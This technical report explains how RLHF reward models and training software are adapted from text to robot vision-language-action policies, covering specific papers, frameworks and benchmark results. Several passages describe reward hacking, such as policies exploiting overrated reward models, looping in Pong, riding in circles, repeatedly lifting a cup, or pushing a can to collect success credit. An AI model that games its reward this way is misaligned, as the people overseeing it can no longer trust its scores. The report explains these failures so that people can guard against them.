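# Reward models and infrastructure for extending RLHF from text to robot actions

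## How RLHF works for text and how robots came to use tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the first model then trains to score well with the second. AI companies used RLHF to turn language models that could only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Many robots now run on closely related models that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements instead of words. Applying RLHF to these models takes a good deal of new engineering because of how the text version works and how a robot's model represents movements.

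Engineers call the model being trained the policy. It maps what it observes to a probability distribution over its possible next actions. A chat model observes the conversation so far and picks the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

### Training a language model on human preferences

The standard method for text comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next token of internet text, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

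The first step is imitation. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to reproduce those answers token by token. The resulting policy behaves roughly as intended and later serves as a fixed reference.

In the second step, the contractors ranked responses instead of writing them, ordering four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference labels, one for each pair, and each label records which of the two responses the contractor judged better. Ouyang and colleagues then built the reward model from the imitation-trained language model. They removed the final layer, which picks tokens, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

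To turn comparisons into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model gives output A a score of 1.2 and output B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Training compares this prediction with the labeller's choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that choice, which is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. If the labeller chose B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and can push them past each other. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. A reward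 model fitted this way therefore ranks outputs, but the formula doesn't indicate whether both outputs in a pair are acceptable or both are terrible.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

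The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy answers about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores each answer, this time without human involvement. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes answers that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. The expectation comes from a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The amount by which an action's result exceeds this estimate is called the advantage. Each episode ends after one prompt, one response and one score.

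Left to itself, this step goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited range of responses, and a policy that pushes hard on the score will find outputs that the model overrates. That is reward hacking, raising the score without doing what people wanted. The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained policy, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

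Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes outputs from the new policy, divides the new policy's probability for each output by the reference's, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy is four times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm is 1.39, so with β at 0.1 that answer needs 0.14 more reward to offset the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to its demonstrations, while a small one lets it move further away. The calculation takes little compute for text because a language model already produces a probability for every token.

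The payoff was large. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Simulated robots came first

Researchers trained game-playing and simulated robot policies from human preferences before they applied the method to chat. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to human comparisons and used it to train policies on Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of those scores. With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the tasks' true reward. The researchers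 also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues ran into some problems that arise with bodies but not with text. The original tasks penalised large torques (turning forces at the joints), and they removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and got strange results. In Pong, for example, a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

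Earlier work gives fairly good evidence that preferences can train a robot in simulation, but those policies were networks that started from random settings, and their practice attempts took little time and carried little risk. The open question is whether preferences can also train large pretrained policies on real robots, where attempts are slower and can break things. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to people's comparisons of real robot episodes, so the second step of RLHF carries over to hardware. They judged that PPO, the algorithm usually used in the third step, needs too many attempts for real-world use, and trained their policy another way.

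### Movements as tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the term in *RT-2* (2023). They took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on a mix of the original web data and robot demonstrations, which were collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. They hoped the model's web knowledge of objects and words would carry over to the robot, and to a degree it did. RT-2 could place an object on a particular number or icon, although no robot demonstration had included such a command.

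A language model can only output tokens, so movements had to become tokens. RT-2's robot needs eight values at each step: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how far it turns, one for how far it opens, and a signal that the task is over. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each of the seven continuous values into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, so an action token gives the bin for one value at one step. If sideways movement ranges from −5 cm to +5 cm per step, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and a movement of +2 cm falls in bin 179, counting from zero. The model outputs the token for 179, and the robot's software converts it back into a movement of 2 cm, accurate to within a fraction of a millimetre.

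*OpenVLA* (2024) used the same format in an openly released model with seven billion parameters. Its language model, Llama 2, had only 100 spare slots in its vocabulary, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens with robot actions. They set the bins to span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the training data so that a few extreme movements would not widen every bin. Each action takes seven tokens. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on 970,000 demonstrations, with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

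*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), reports that most VLAs are trained by imitation. In RLHF, that is only the first step, but the token format makes the remaining steps possible too. The network gives a probability for each of the seven tokens, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole action. The KL penalty can then be computed exactly as it is for text, though text software may still need changes to run the training.

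### Compressed tokens

Simple binning suits slow robots. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three actions a second and OpenVLA about six, while laundry-folding robots in more recent experiments take 50 commands a second. To keep up, the policy predicts an action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions that the robot executes before it queries the model again. Binning a chunk produces a very long sequence of tokens. At 50 actions a second, a two-armed robot with 14 values per action needs 700 tokens for each second of movement.

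Another problem, besides length, is that at high rates each action is nearly the same as the one before it, so a model can achieve a low loss by repeating the last token and learn very little. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *FAST* with a toy problem in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they sampled the same curve more finely, from 25 steps up to 800, the error climbed until the network copied its first value. On real robots, policies with binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table at 20 actions a second or folding shirts at 50.

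FAST, their remedy, compresses the chunk before the model sees it. It first rescales each dimension to a common range. A discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, then rewrites each dimension's path over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. Scaling and rounding reduce most of the wave coefficients to zero. The remaining list, with the slowest waves first, goes through byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent combinations into single tokens and which many language models use on text. Every step runs in reverse to recover the movement, with a small loss from the rounding. Pertsch and colleagues counted the average number of tokens for one second of movement under both schemes:

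| Robot data | Values per action | Actions per second | Tokens, simple bins | Tokens, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Because of the compression, each FAST token describes part of the shape of a whole second of movement, so reinforcement learning cannot trace a bump halfway through to a single token. The model still assigns each token a probability, so training can still use the KL penalty.

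### Continuous actions, and what robots use in 2026

Other policies output numbers directly instead of tokens. The simplest way is to replace the language model's output layer with a small network that produces the numbers, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) did with OpenVLA. The more influential way is flow matching. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as starting from random noise and moving it, step by step, into a chunk of future actions that fits what the robot observes. For the shirt-folding robot, it starts with 700 random numbers. The network takes these numbers, the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a velocity for each number. Each number moves slightly according to its velocity, and the process repeats until the noise has become 50 commands of 14 values each.

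The best-known example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Pertsch and colleagues compared with a version of itself that used FAST tokens. The flow-matching version ran a 300-million-parameter "action expert" for ten steps and produced a second of movement within 100 milliseconds. The token version ran a two-billion-parameter language model once per token and took about 750 milliseconds. But the token version reached the same performance with a fifth of the computing time in training. In tests on unfamiliar tabletops, it also followed instructions better than the flow-matching version, which often ignored them. Pertsch and colleagues left open which design is best.

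Developers have since leaned towards continuous output. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, announced in April 2026, attaches an 860-million-parameter action expert to a four-billion-parameter language model, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. NVIDIA built GR00T N1, the first in its series of models for humanoid robots, around a diffusion transformer, an approach closely related to flow matching that also turns noise into continuous actions. Other research groups now reuse Physical Intelligence's flow-matching design, as in *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) and *GroundingPI* (2026).

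Some robot models still use tokens. In OpenTau, a third-party reimplementation of π0.7, the language model predicts FAST tokens while the action expert generates the continuous chunk. If the original does the same, a leading robot model of 2026 uses both formats, with flow matching for the movements. *FASTer* (2025) still relies on tokens alone, adding a learned compressor and faster decoding. The VLA architecture may itself eventually be replaced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Nvidia had previewed a successor, GR00T N2, built on a different architecture that the company calls a world action model.

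The shift to flow matching complicates RLHF because the third step relies on the probability of the chosen action, which a flow-matching policy does not directly output.

### The job

Extending RLHF to robots means rebuilding it for physical behaviour. The reward model has to score an episode, which is one whole attempt at a task, from video and robot data instead of a paragraph of text. People have to label episodes by watching recordings, which may not show the force on a joint or how close a blade came to a hand. The training loop has to improve a large pretrained policy, whether or not it uses tokens, from far fewer attempts than a chat model gets. Before the policy runs at full speed near people, someone has to test whether a higher score means better and safer behaviour.

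## What text RLHF software assumes and where robot control breaks it

Research groups usually build on an open framework instead of writing an RLHF training loop from scratch. The framework provides code for generating responses, scoring them and updating the model, and it can spread that work across many GPUs. The main ones are TRL from Hugging Face, OpenRLHF, verl (often written veRL) from ByteDance and its partners, and NeMo-RL from NVIDIA. All four were built for language models, so a robotics group that adopts one has to work out which parts depend on the output being text.

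### One training step for text

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* includes an example that trains a four-billion-parameter language model on maths problems. Each step begins with 128 prompts. vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, generates eight responses to each prompt, or 1,024 in total, each up to 64,000 tokens long. The framework turns the tokens back into text and passes it to a scorer. In RLHF the scorer is a trained reward model, which can run on its own server, but for maths it is a short Python function that compares the response with the known answer. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, applies the KL penalty, updates the policy's weights and copies the new weights to vLLM for the next step.

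The scorer is the part most tied to text. A custom reward function in OpenRLHF receives three lists of strings: the prompts, the prompts with their responses, and the correct answers. A beginner's example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a higher reward to responses with more distinct letters. Neither function has an input for video or for when something happened.

### Turns and images

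OpenRLHF still defaults to one prompt, one response and one reward, but all four frameworks now support multi-turn training, in which the model acts, receives a reply from an environment and acts again. An OpenRLHF user writes a "reset" function that starts an episode and a "step" function that takes the model's output and returns a reward, feedback and a signal for whether the episode is over. In April 2026 OpenRLHF added support for images, such as screenshots, in the feedback. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a similar loop with custom tools. The environments in NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training* return observations along with rewards and can report several named rewards separately.

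So a text framework can already handle a sequence of actions and images, but its image support has gaps. With models that take images, OpenRLHF can't train the value function that PPO needs or pack several short sequences into one to save computing time. Both limits affect robot control, because a robot episode consists of many short exchanges with images.

TRL has a different mismatch, because its training loop relies on tool calls. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the trainer searches each output for a tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model stops calling tools. Hugging Face advises giving tools descriptive names, such as "guess" for a word game, rather than using a generic "step" that accepts any action. OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens and no tool name, so the loop would end after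 the first output without running anything. A robotics group would have to use TRL's lower-level option and write the whole loop itself.

### A context that only the model changes

When a language model writes a response, each new input is the old input plus the token the model just chose, so one call to the inference engine can produce the whole response. In multi-turn training, outside replies interrupt generation, but a word game, for example, doesn't change until the model makes its next guess.

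After each action, the model receives a new camera image and new joint positions, which depend on friction, whether a cup slipped and whether somebody moved a plate. It can't produce its tenth action until the robot has carried out the ninth and a camera has recorded the result. A model that outputs actions in chunks of several at a time needs new observations less often, but it still needs them.

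A robot episode also involves more data than a chat answer. A policy that acts five times a second for 30 seconds, using seven action tokens per step, outputs 7 × 5 × 30 = 1,050 tokens. That is about the length of a long chat answer, but the robot also takes in 150 new images along the way. If the model represents each image with 256 tokens, the images add 38,400 tokens and make up 97% of the total. TRL sets one token limit for the entire conversation, including the environment's replies, and Hugging Face gives the usual default as 256 to 1,024. The action tokens alone would exceed the top of that range.

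A two-armed robot with 14 joints and 50 commands a second produces 14 × 50 × 30 = 21,000 numbers in the same 30 seconds. At the rate Pertsch and colleagues measured for shirt folding, FAST would compress these to about 1,590 tokens. A robot that executes one-second chunks would query the model 30 times instead of 1,500.

Even short episodes produce a lot of data to store during training. *LaST-R1* (2026) trained a VLA with verl, using chunks of eight actions, or 56 tokens. Its longest simulated episodes could run for 576 steps, which is 72 chunks and 4,032 action tokens. Each round of training used 512 episodes. With one image per chunk, the software has to keep up to about 37,000 images until the update is finished, whereas a text framework would keep 512 strings.

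### A readable answer with one score at the end

A text reward model scores the same words the user reads. Action tokens have no meaning as text, even when they replace rare text tokens, as in OpenVLA and the baseline model of *VLANeXt Family* (2026). If the framework decodes the action tokens for a perfect grasp into text, it produces a string of unrelated fragments that a reward model trained on chat answers has no basis for scoring.

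Whether a robot action is correct depends on the scene, so converting the tokens into numbers isn't enough to score it. Moving the gripper 2 cm to the left is correct if the cup is there and wrong if somebody's hand is. To judge the outcome, the scorer has to receive images, joint positions or the internal state of a simulator. A short program can check whether a can is standing next to a pot in a simulator, but on a real table that check requires a person or another model.

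Text RLHF also gives one score to a finished response. Newer interfaces in OpenRLHF and NeMo-RL can return a reward at every turn, but a turn can still be too coarse for a robot. If each turn is a chunk of 25 actions run at 50 per second, one reward covers half a second, so a collision at the third action gets the same reward as the recovery that follows.

Hugging Face recommends that reward functions check the final state and not the path, so that the model can find its own strategies. This works for Sudoku, where any route to a correct grid is acceptable, but it is bad advice for a robot near people. An arm that delivers a cup after hitting somebody's wrist ends in the same state as an arm that delivers it safely. NVIDIA's named rewards would let a robotics group report task success and harm as separate numbers, but the group would still need a way to detect collisions.

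### Samples that cost little and a world that waits

Text training uses samples generously. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value function and instead compares several attempts at the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. The usual remedy is to discard these groups and generate more. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, this wastes 43% of groups because all eight attempts succeed.

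This waste is tolerable when a sample is a paragraph. A round of 512 episodes lasting 30 seconds each would take one real robot more than four hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. GRPO also needs the eight attempts to start from the same situation. With text, the software copies the prompt. A simulator can restore a saved state, but on a real table somebody has to put the cup back, and its position will never be exactly the same. Researchers can spread the attempts across many robots, as in *SOP* (2026), where a fleet sends its experience and people's interventions to a central learner, but every attempt still takes physical time.

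A bad text sample also does no damage during training. But reinforcement learning depends on trying unlikely outputs, and on a robot, an unlikely movement can drive the gripper into the table.

A language model can also be interrupted while generating a response without its prompt changing. Some of OpenRLHF's modes let the trainer update the model's weights partway through a response, so that one response mixes tokens from the old and new versions. A robot's surroundings, however, keep changing while its policy computes. If the arm stops until the next chunk of actions is ready, it moves in jerks. If it keeps moving, a policy as slow as the token version of π0 acts on an image that is three-quarters of a second old.

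*VLASH*, a framework for running VLAs on robots, computes the next actions while the arm is still executing the previous ones, accounting for the state the arm will have reached by then. It runs π0.5, a later model in the π0 series, more than 30 times a second on one consumer GPU. A simulator can pause its clock while the model computes, so a policy trained that way is never exposed to this delay.

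### VLA-RL treats an episode as a conversation

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept as much of the text method as they could in *VLA-RL* by treating a robot episode as a multi-turn conversation. In each turn, the policy receives the current image and the instruction and replies with seven action tokens. The software converts these tokens into a movement, the simulator executes it, and the new image opens the next turn. Each reply has a probability, just as text does, so PPO works with its formula unchanged.

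The input doesn't grow over the episode as it would in a chat, because OpenVLA, the model being trained, receives only the current image and the instruction. The software stores each turn as a separate record with its image, action, reward and token probabilities.

Lu and colleagues used a reward with two parts. The simulator rewarded completing the task, and a second model added smaller rewards along the way. They built this second model from a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and trained it on labels produced by a program, without anyone judging the episodes. The program cut successful episodes wherever the gripper opened or closed markedly. Within each piece, it looked for moments when the arm had nearly stopped, which often mark the end of a movement, and labelled the actions leading up to them as good. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss what matters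 in more dexterous tasks. For instance, a robot can wipe a table well without pausing or changing its grip.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 76.5% after imitation to 81.0%. GRAPE, an earlier method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected episodes, reached 79.2%. Lu and colleagues say their policy matches π0-FAST, the token version of π0, but in their results it comes close only on the set of long tasks, where it scored 59.8% and π0-FAST scored 60.2%. Over all four sets, π0-FAST averaged 85.5%.

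Their tests on one set of tasks indicate which parts of the system mattered:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.7% |
| Full VLA-RL | 90.2% |
| Without the added progress rewards | 85.8% |
| Without choosing tasks by current success rate | 88.0% |
| With less random sampling | 85.8% |
| Without training the value function first | 80.0% |
| With a learning rate ten times higher | 0.2% |

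With 500 test episodes per set, a two-point gap could be chance, but the larger gaps are more convincing. Starting with an untrained value function left the policy worse than it had been after imitation, and too high a learning rate destroyed it. Adapting the software therefore involves tuning settings as well as connecting a simulator, since even settings that seem minor can undo the benefit of the training.

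One GPU runs vLLM and the others train, an arrangement Lu and colleagues took from OpenRLHF and a similar text RLHF framework. They had to write their own vLLM extension for OpenVLA because the standard generation code gave wrong results on large batches. They also gave each training GPU its own share of the simulators, since rendering images takes up GPU memory too.

### SimpleVLA-RL replaces the rollout in verl

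*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) builds on verl and mainly changes the function that produces samples. The original function makes one call to generate responses for a batch of prompts. The new one starts many simulators in parallel and runs a loop. On each pass, the policy outputs a chunk of actions for each simulator, the simulators execute the chunks and return new observations, and the software records the step and drops the simulators whose tasks are over. Chunks contain 8 actions on LIBERO and 25 on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

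The official version of OpenVLA-OFT, the faster successor to OpenVLA, outputs continuous numbers. Li and colleagues also changed the policy to output action tokens again, because GRPO has to sample different actions and compute the probability of each.

An episode scores 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise, and every token in the episode gets that score. A clumsy grasp therefore gets the same credit as a careful one if the task succeeds. There is no learned reward model or human feedback. Li and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which saved the memory a reference policy would have used and left the policy freer to try new behaviour. Removing the penalty is safer here than in RLHF because a policy that scores well has at least passed the simulator's test. A policy can fool a learned reward model, so there is more reason to keep the penalty when using one.

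The gains were much larger than in VLA-RL:

| Test | Imitation only | After SimpleVLA-RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Real robot arms, four tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

In the second row, practice in a simulator made up for almost all the missing demonstrations. The last row is the only real-world evidence from either project. All the training took place in simulation, and each task had 50 real trials. Success rose from 38% to 70% at stacking bowls but only from 0% to 14% at picking up a bottle, so the robot still failed more often than it succeeded overall.

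The method also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. On five RoboTwin tasks, a model with no task demonstrations scored 0% before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, it improved from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%. The model without demonstrations stayed at 0% because GRPO compares attempts within a group, and when they all fail, every attempt's advantage is zero.

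Li and colleagues trained a policy to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the can being picked up and put down, but after training, the policy pushed it across the table instead. They call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery, comparable to the new reasoning strategies that language models have found through reinforcement learning. Whether it is one depends on what people wanted, since pushing a sealed can is quick and harmless but pushing an open one may spill it. The simulator gives a reward of 1 whether the policy lifts or pushes the can, while a person comparing the two episodes could prefer one.

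### What carries over

Neither project used human feedback after the demonstrations. VLA-RL learned from a success check and automatic labels, and SimpleVLA-RL learned from a success check alone. Together they are good evidence that the third step of RLHF, reinforcement learning, works on robot policies that output tokens, but they didn't test the second step, fitting a reward model to people's judgements.

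The frameworks have since begun to support robots. In August 2026 verl announced verl-vla, which supports human-in-the-loop data collection, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, in simulators and on real robots. NVIDIA supports OpenVLA-OFT and the flow-matching model π0.5 in Cosmos-RL, a framework separate from NeMo-RL. A group starting now can therefore reuse much of the existing rollout code, although scheduling the simulators efficiently is a separate problem. It would still have to supply the parts that turn human judgements of physical behaviour into a reward.

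| Component | Reuse, modify or build | What a robot requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training across many GPUs | Reuse | The same weight updates as for text |
| PPO or GRPO, and the KL penalty | Reuse for token policies | The probability of each action, which flow-matching policies do not directly output |
| Bradley-Terry loss | Reuse | Two scores to compare, whether they come from texts or episodes |
| Inference engine | Modify | Support for VLAs, correct action probabilities and answers in time for the next movement |
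| Rollout loop | Modify | A new observation after every action or chunk |
| Episode storage | Modify | Images, robot state and times alongside the tokens |
| Value function | Modify | Images as input, and training before the policy starts to change |
| Scoring interface | Modify | Video and robot data instead of strings, with separate scores at different moments |
| Robot connection | Build | Resets, speed and force limits, and a way to stop the arm |
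| Reward model | Build | Scores for physical behaviour that agree with people's judgements |
| Labelling tools | Build | A way for people to compare episodes and mark harm |

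## Choosing what the reward model reads and what it scores

A reward model's input and output are settled for text, but for a robot the builder has to choose both. The input might be a photograph of the table, a whole video, or the command the policy is about to send to the motors. The output might be a single judgment at the end of the attempt or a score several times a second. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing models in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and found that researchers often use similar terms for models that solve different problems.

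### Before or after the action

Most general robot reward models score video of what has already happened. They take camera images and an instruction and estimate how far the task has advanced, without using the robot's commands. This lets them learn from almost any footage. For example, they can learn what opening a drawer looks like from videos of both human hands and robot grippers, even though the two share no commands.

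The drawback is that such a model can't judge an action until its effects appear on camera. If the policy proposes to swing the arm into a glass, the score can't drop until the camera shows the collision. The model also gets no grip force readings, so it may not detect that a gripper is squeezing a tomato too hard until the skin splits.

An action verifier scores a proposed action before the robot carries it out, so the robot's software can discard a bad action and pick another. Its input is the current image, the instruction and the proposed action. The outcome doesn't exist yet when the verifier scores the action, so the verifier has to learn from something else.

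### What goes in

A single image takes the least compute to score, so the reward model can score it quickly while the robot works. But the same image can appear at different points in a task. A gripper next to a closed drawer may have just closed it or may be about to open it.

A video of the episode so far resolves many of these cases but requires more computing per score. A video of the whole episode gives the most evidence, but it is only available after the attempt ends, so it can't guide the robot during that attempt.

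A model can also compare images from before and after a movement. It then only has to judge whether things got better or worse, which is easier than judging how complete a task is. But errors accumulate over many small comparisons. If each comparison is off by 0.02 at random, the sum of 100 comparisons will typically be off by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole task.

Each of these models also needs a description of the goal. An instruction is easy to write but leaves out physical detail. For example, "put the cup by the sink" doesn't specify how close the cup should be or which way up. A goal image or a demonstration supplies that detail, though Zhang and colleagues warn that a change of camera angle, robot or room layout can make the comparison inaccurate.

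A reward computed from simulator state, like SimpleVLA-RL's success check, can use exact object positions and contact forces, but it usually works only in simulation.

On a real robot, force and touch sensors could supply part of that information. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding them, along with joint readings, to catch unstable grasps and early contact failures that video misses. Any limit on contact force would also require force measurements. But videos of people doing chores, the largest source of training material, contain no force readings and so can't teach a model to use them.

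### Scoring actions before they run

The last possible input is the action. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter verifier that takes an image, an instruction and one proposed action and outputs a score. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on pairs of actions with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss, much as in text RLHF.

Kwok and colleagues produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling. They took moments from BridgeV2, a set of more than 40,000 real robot episodes, and had a policy propose several actions for each moment. In each pair of proposals, they labelled the one numerically closer to the demonstrator's action as better. For example, if the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm to the left, a proposal of 1.8 cm is labelled better than one of 0.5 cm.

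When the robot runs, OpenVLA generates a few actions. The software fits a bell curve to their movements and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should open or close. It then draws 16 candidates from the curve, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. Drawing from the curve takes far less computation than running OpenVLA 16 times.

| Test | OpenVLA alone | With RoboMonkey |
|---|---|---|
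| Real robot, four unfamiliar tasks | 35% | 60% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 49.8% | 56.5% |

On the real robot, RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts and OpenVLA in 14. V-GPS, an earlier method that ranks actions with a learned value function, succeeded in 12. In SIMPLER, a simulator that mimics the BridgeV2 robot, RoboMonkey averaged 47.5%, nine points above OpenVLA. Kwok and colleagues also found that a perfect verifier, one that always picked the proposal closest to the demonstrator's action, would cut OpenVLA's action error by 59% when choosing from 10,000 samples.

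These results are good evidence that checking actions in advance helps a weak policy. But the labels score actions by how closely they match a demonstrator's, and a task often allows several good movements. If the demonstrator went around a bowl on the left, an equally safe route on the right counts as an error. The verifier is also not trained on the outcomes of actions, so it has no direct information about harm. Scoring 16 candidates takes about 650 milliseconds, which limits the robot to 1.5 actions a second. Kwok and colleagues used the scores only to choose actions and left the policy's weights unchanged.

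### What comes out

| Output | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end | A simple question with a clear answer | Nothing separates the helpful actions from the rest |
| Progress at each step | Feedback before the task is finished | "Half done" has no natural definition |
| Change in progress | Credit or blame for a particular movement | Errors add up over a long task |
| Ranking | Labellers can compare more easily than they can score | Training needs a number, which someone has to derive from the comparisons |
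| Reward code | Exact rules that people can read and edit | The code needs variables that a camera doesn't supply |

The main trade-off is between rewarding the outcome and rewarding individual steps. An outcome reward is harder to exploit, because the policy gets no reward for actions that only look like progress. But it can't identify which action caused a failure, such as dropping a cup, and a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Step rewards help with both problems but give the policy many more scores to exploit.

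Freeform Preference Learning used rankings, which are the closest match to text RLHF. Reward code replaces the learned reward model with a program. In Eureka, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues cover, a language model writes the program and revises it based on how the policy trained.

### How progress becomes a reward

Suppose a progress model outputs 0.2 when the gripper touches a cup and 0.5 when the cup is in the air. A robot that lifts the cup, puts it back and lifts it again produces the sequence 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5. If training rewards gains and ignores losses, each lift earns 0.3. Ten lifts earn 3, while going straight from 0.2 to a finished task earns only 0.8. The best policy under this reward keeps lifting the cup and never finishes the task.

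In the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

The fix is to charge for losses at the same rate:

r = γ × Φ(next) − Φ(now)

Φ, the potential, is the progress estimate for a situation. γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, the loop pays nothing per cycle:

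| Movement | Progress | Rewarding gains only | Rewarding differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Put back | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Lift again | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With γ at 0.99, a lift pays 0.295 and putting the cup back costs 0.302, so repeating the cycle loses a little.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding this reward to a task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the middle terms cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards, discounted, sum to

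γ^T × Φ(last) − Φ(first)

Every policy starts from the same situation, so if the builder also sets the potential to zero once the episode is over, every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

Using progress as the potential can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as building the potential into the learner's initial value estimates. A good progress model therefore gives the learner a head start, and later experience can correct the estimates if the model is wrong.

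The guarantee holds only if the task has a reward of its own, such as a success check. If progress differences are the only reward and the final potential is included, the total reward is the final progress score minus the first. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever scene the model scores highest, and nothing corrects the model's mistakes.

### VLAC, a model of change

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model from Shanghai AI Lab built on the vision-language model InternVL. VLAC outputs changes in progress directly: given two images and an instruction, it outputs a positive number if the second image is closer to the goal than the first and a negative number if it is further away. Given one image and a different prompt, it outputs whether the task is finished.

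Nobody scored the training videos for progress. Zhai and colleagues used only successful episodes, assumed that later frames show more progress, and calculated each label from the clock:

change = Δt / (T − i)

Here i is the position of the first frame, Δt is the number of frames from it to the second, and T is the length of the video. In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 50 gives 30/80, or 0.375, which is the share of the remaining work that the robot completed. Going from frame 50 back to frame 20 gives −30/50, or −0.6.

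Time is a crude measure of progress, so they added corrections. If fewer than 1% of the pixels differed between two frames, they set the label to zero. In 5% of samples, they replaced the instruction with one from another video and set the label to zero, so that the model couldn't ignore the instruction. They also included every pair in reverse order to teach the model to recognize backward progress. For the completion question, they labeled frames from the first 80% of a video as unfinished and frames from the last 5% as finished, and left the frames in between unlabeled. The training data included more than 3,000 hours of human video, 1,200 hours of public robot data and about 15 hours from their own robots.

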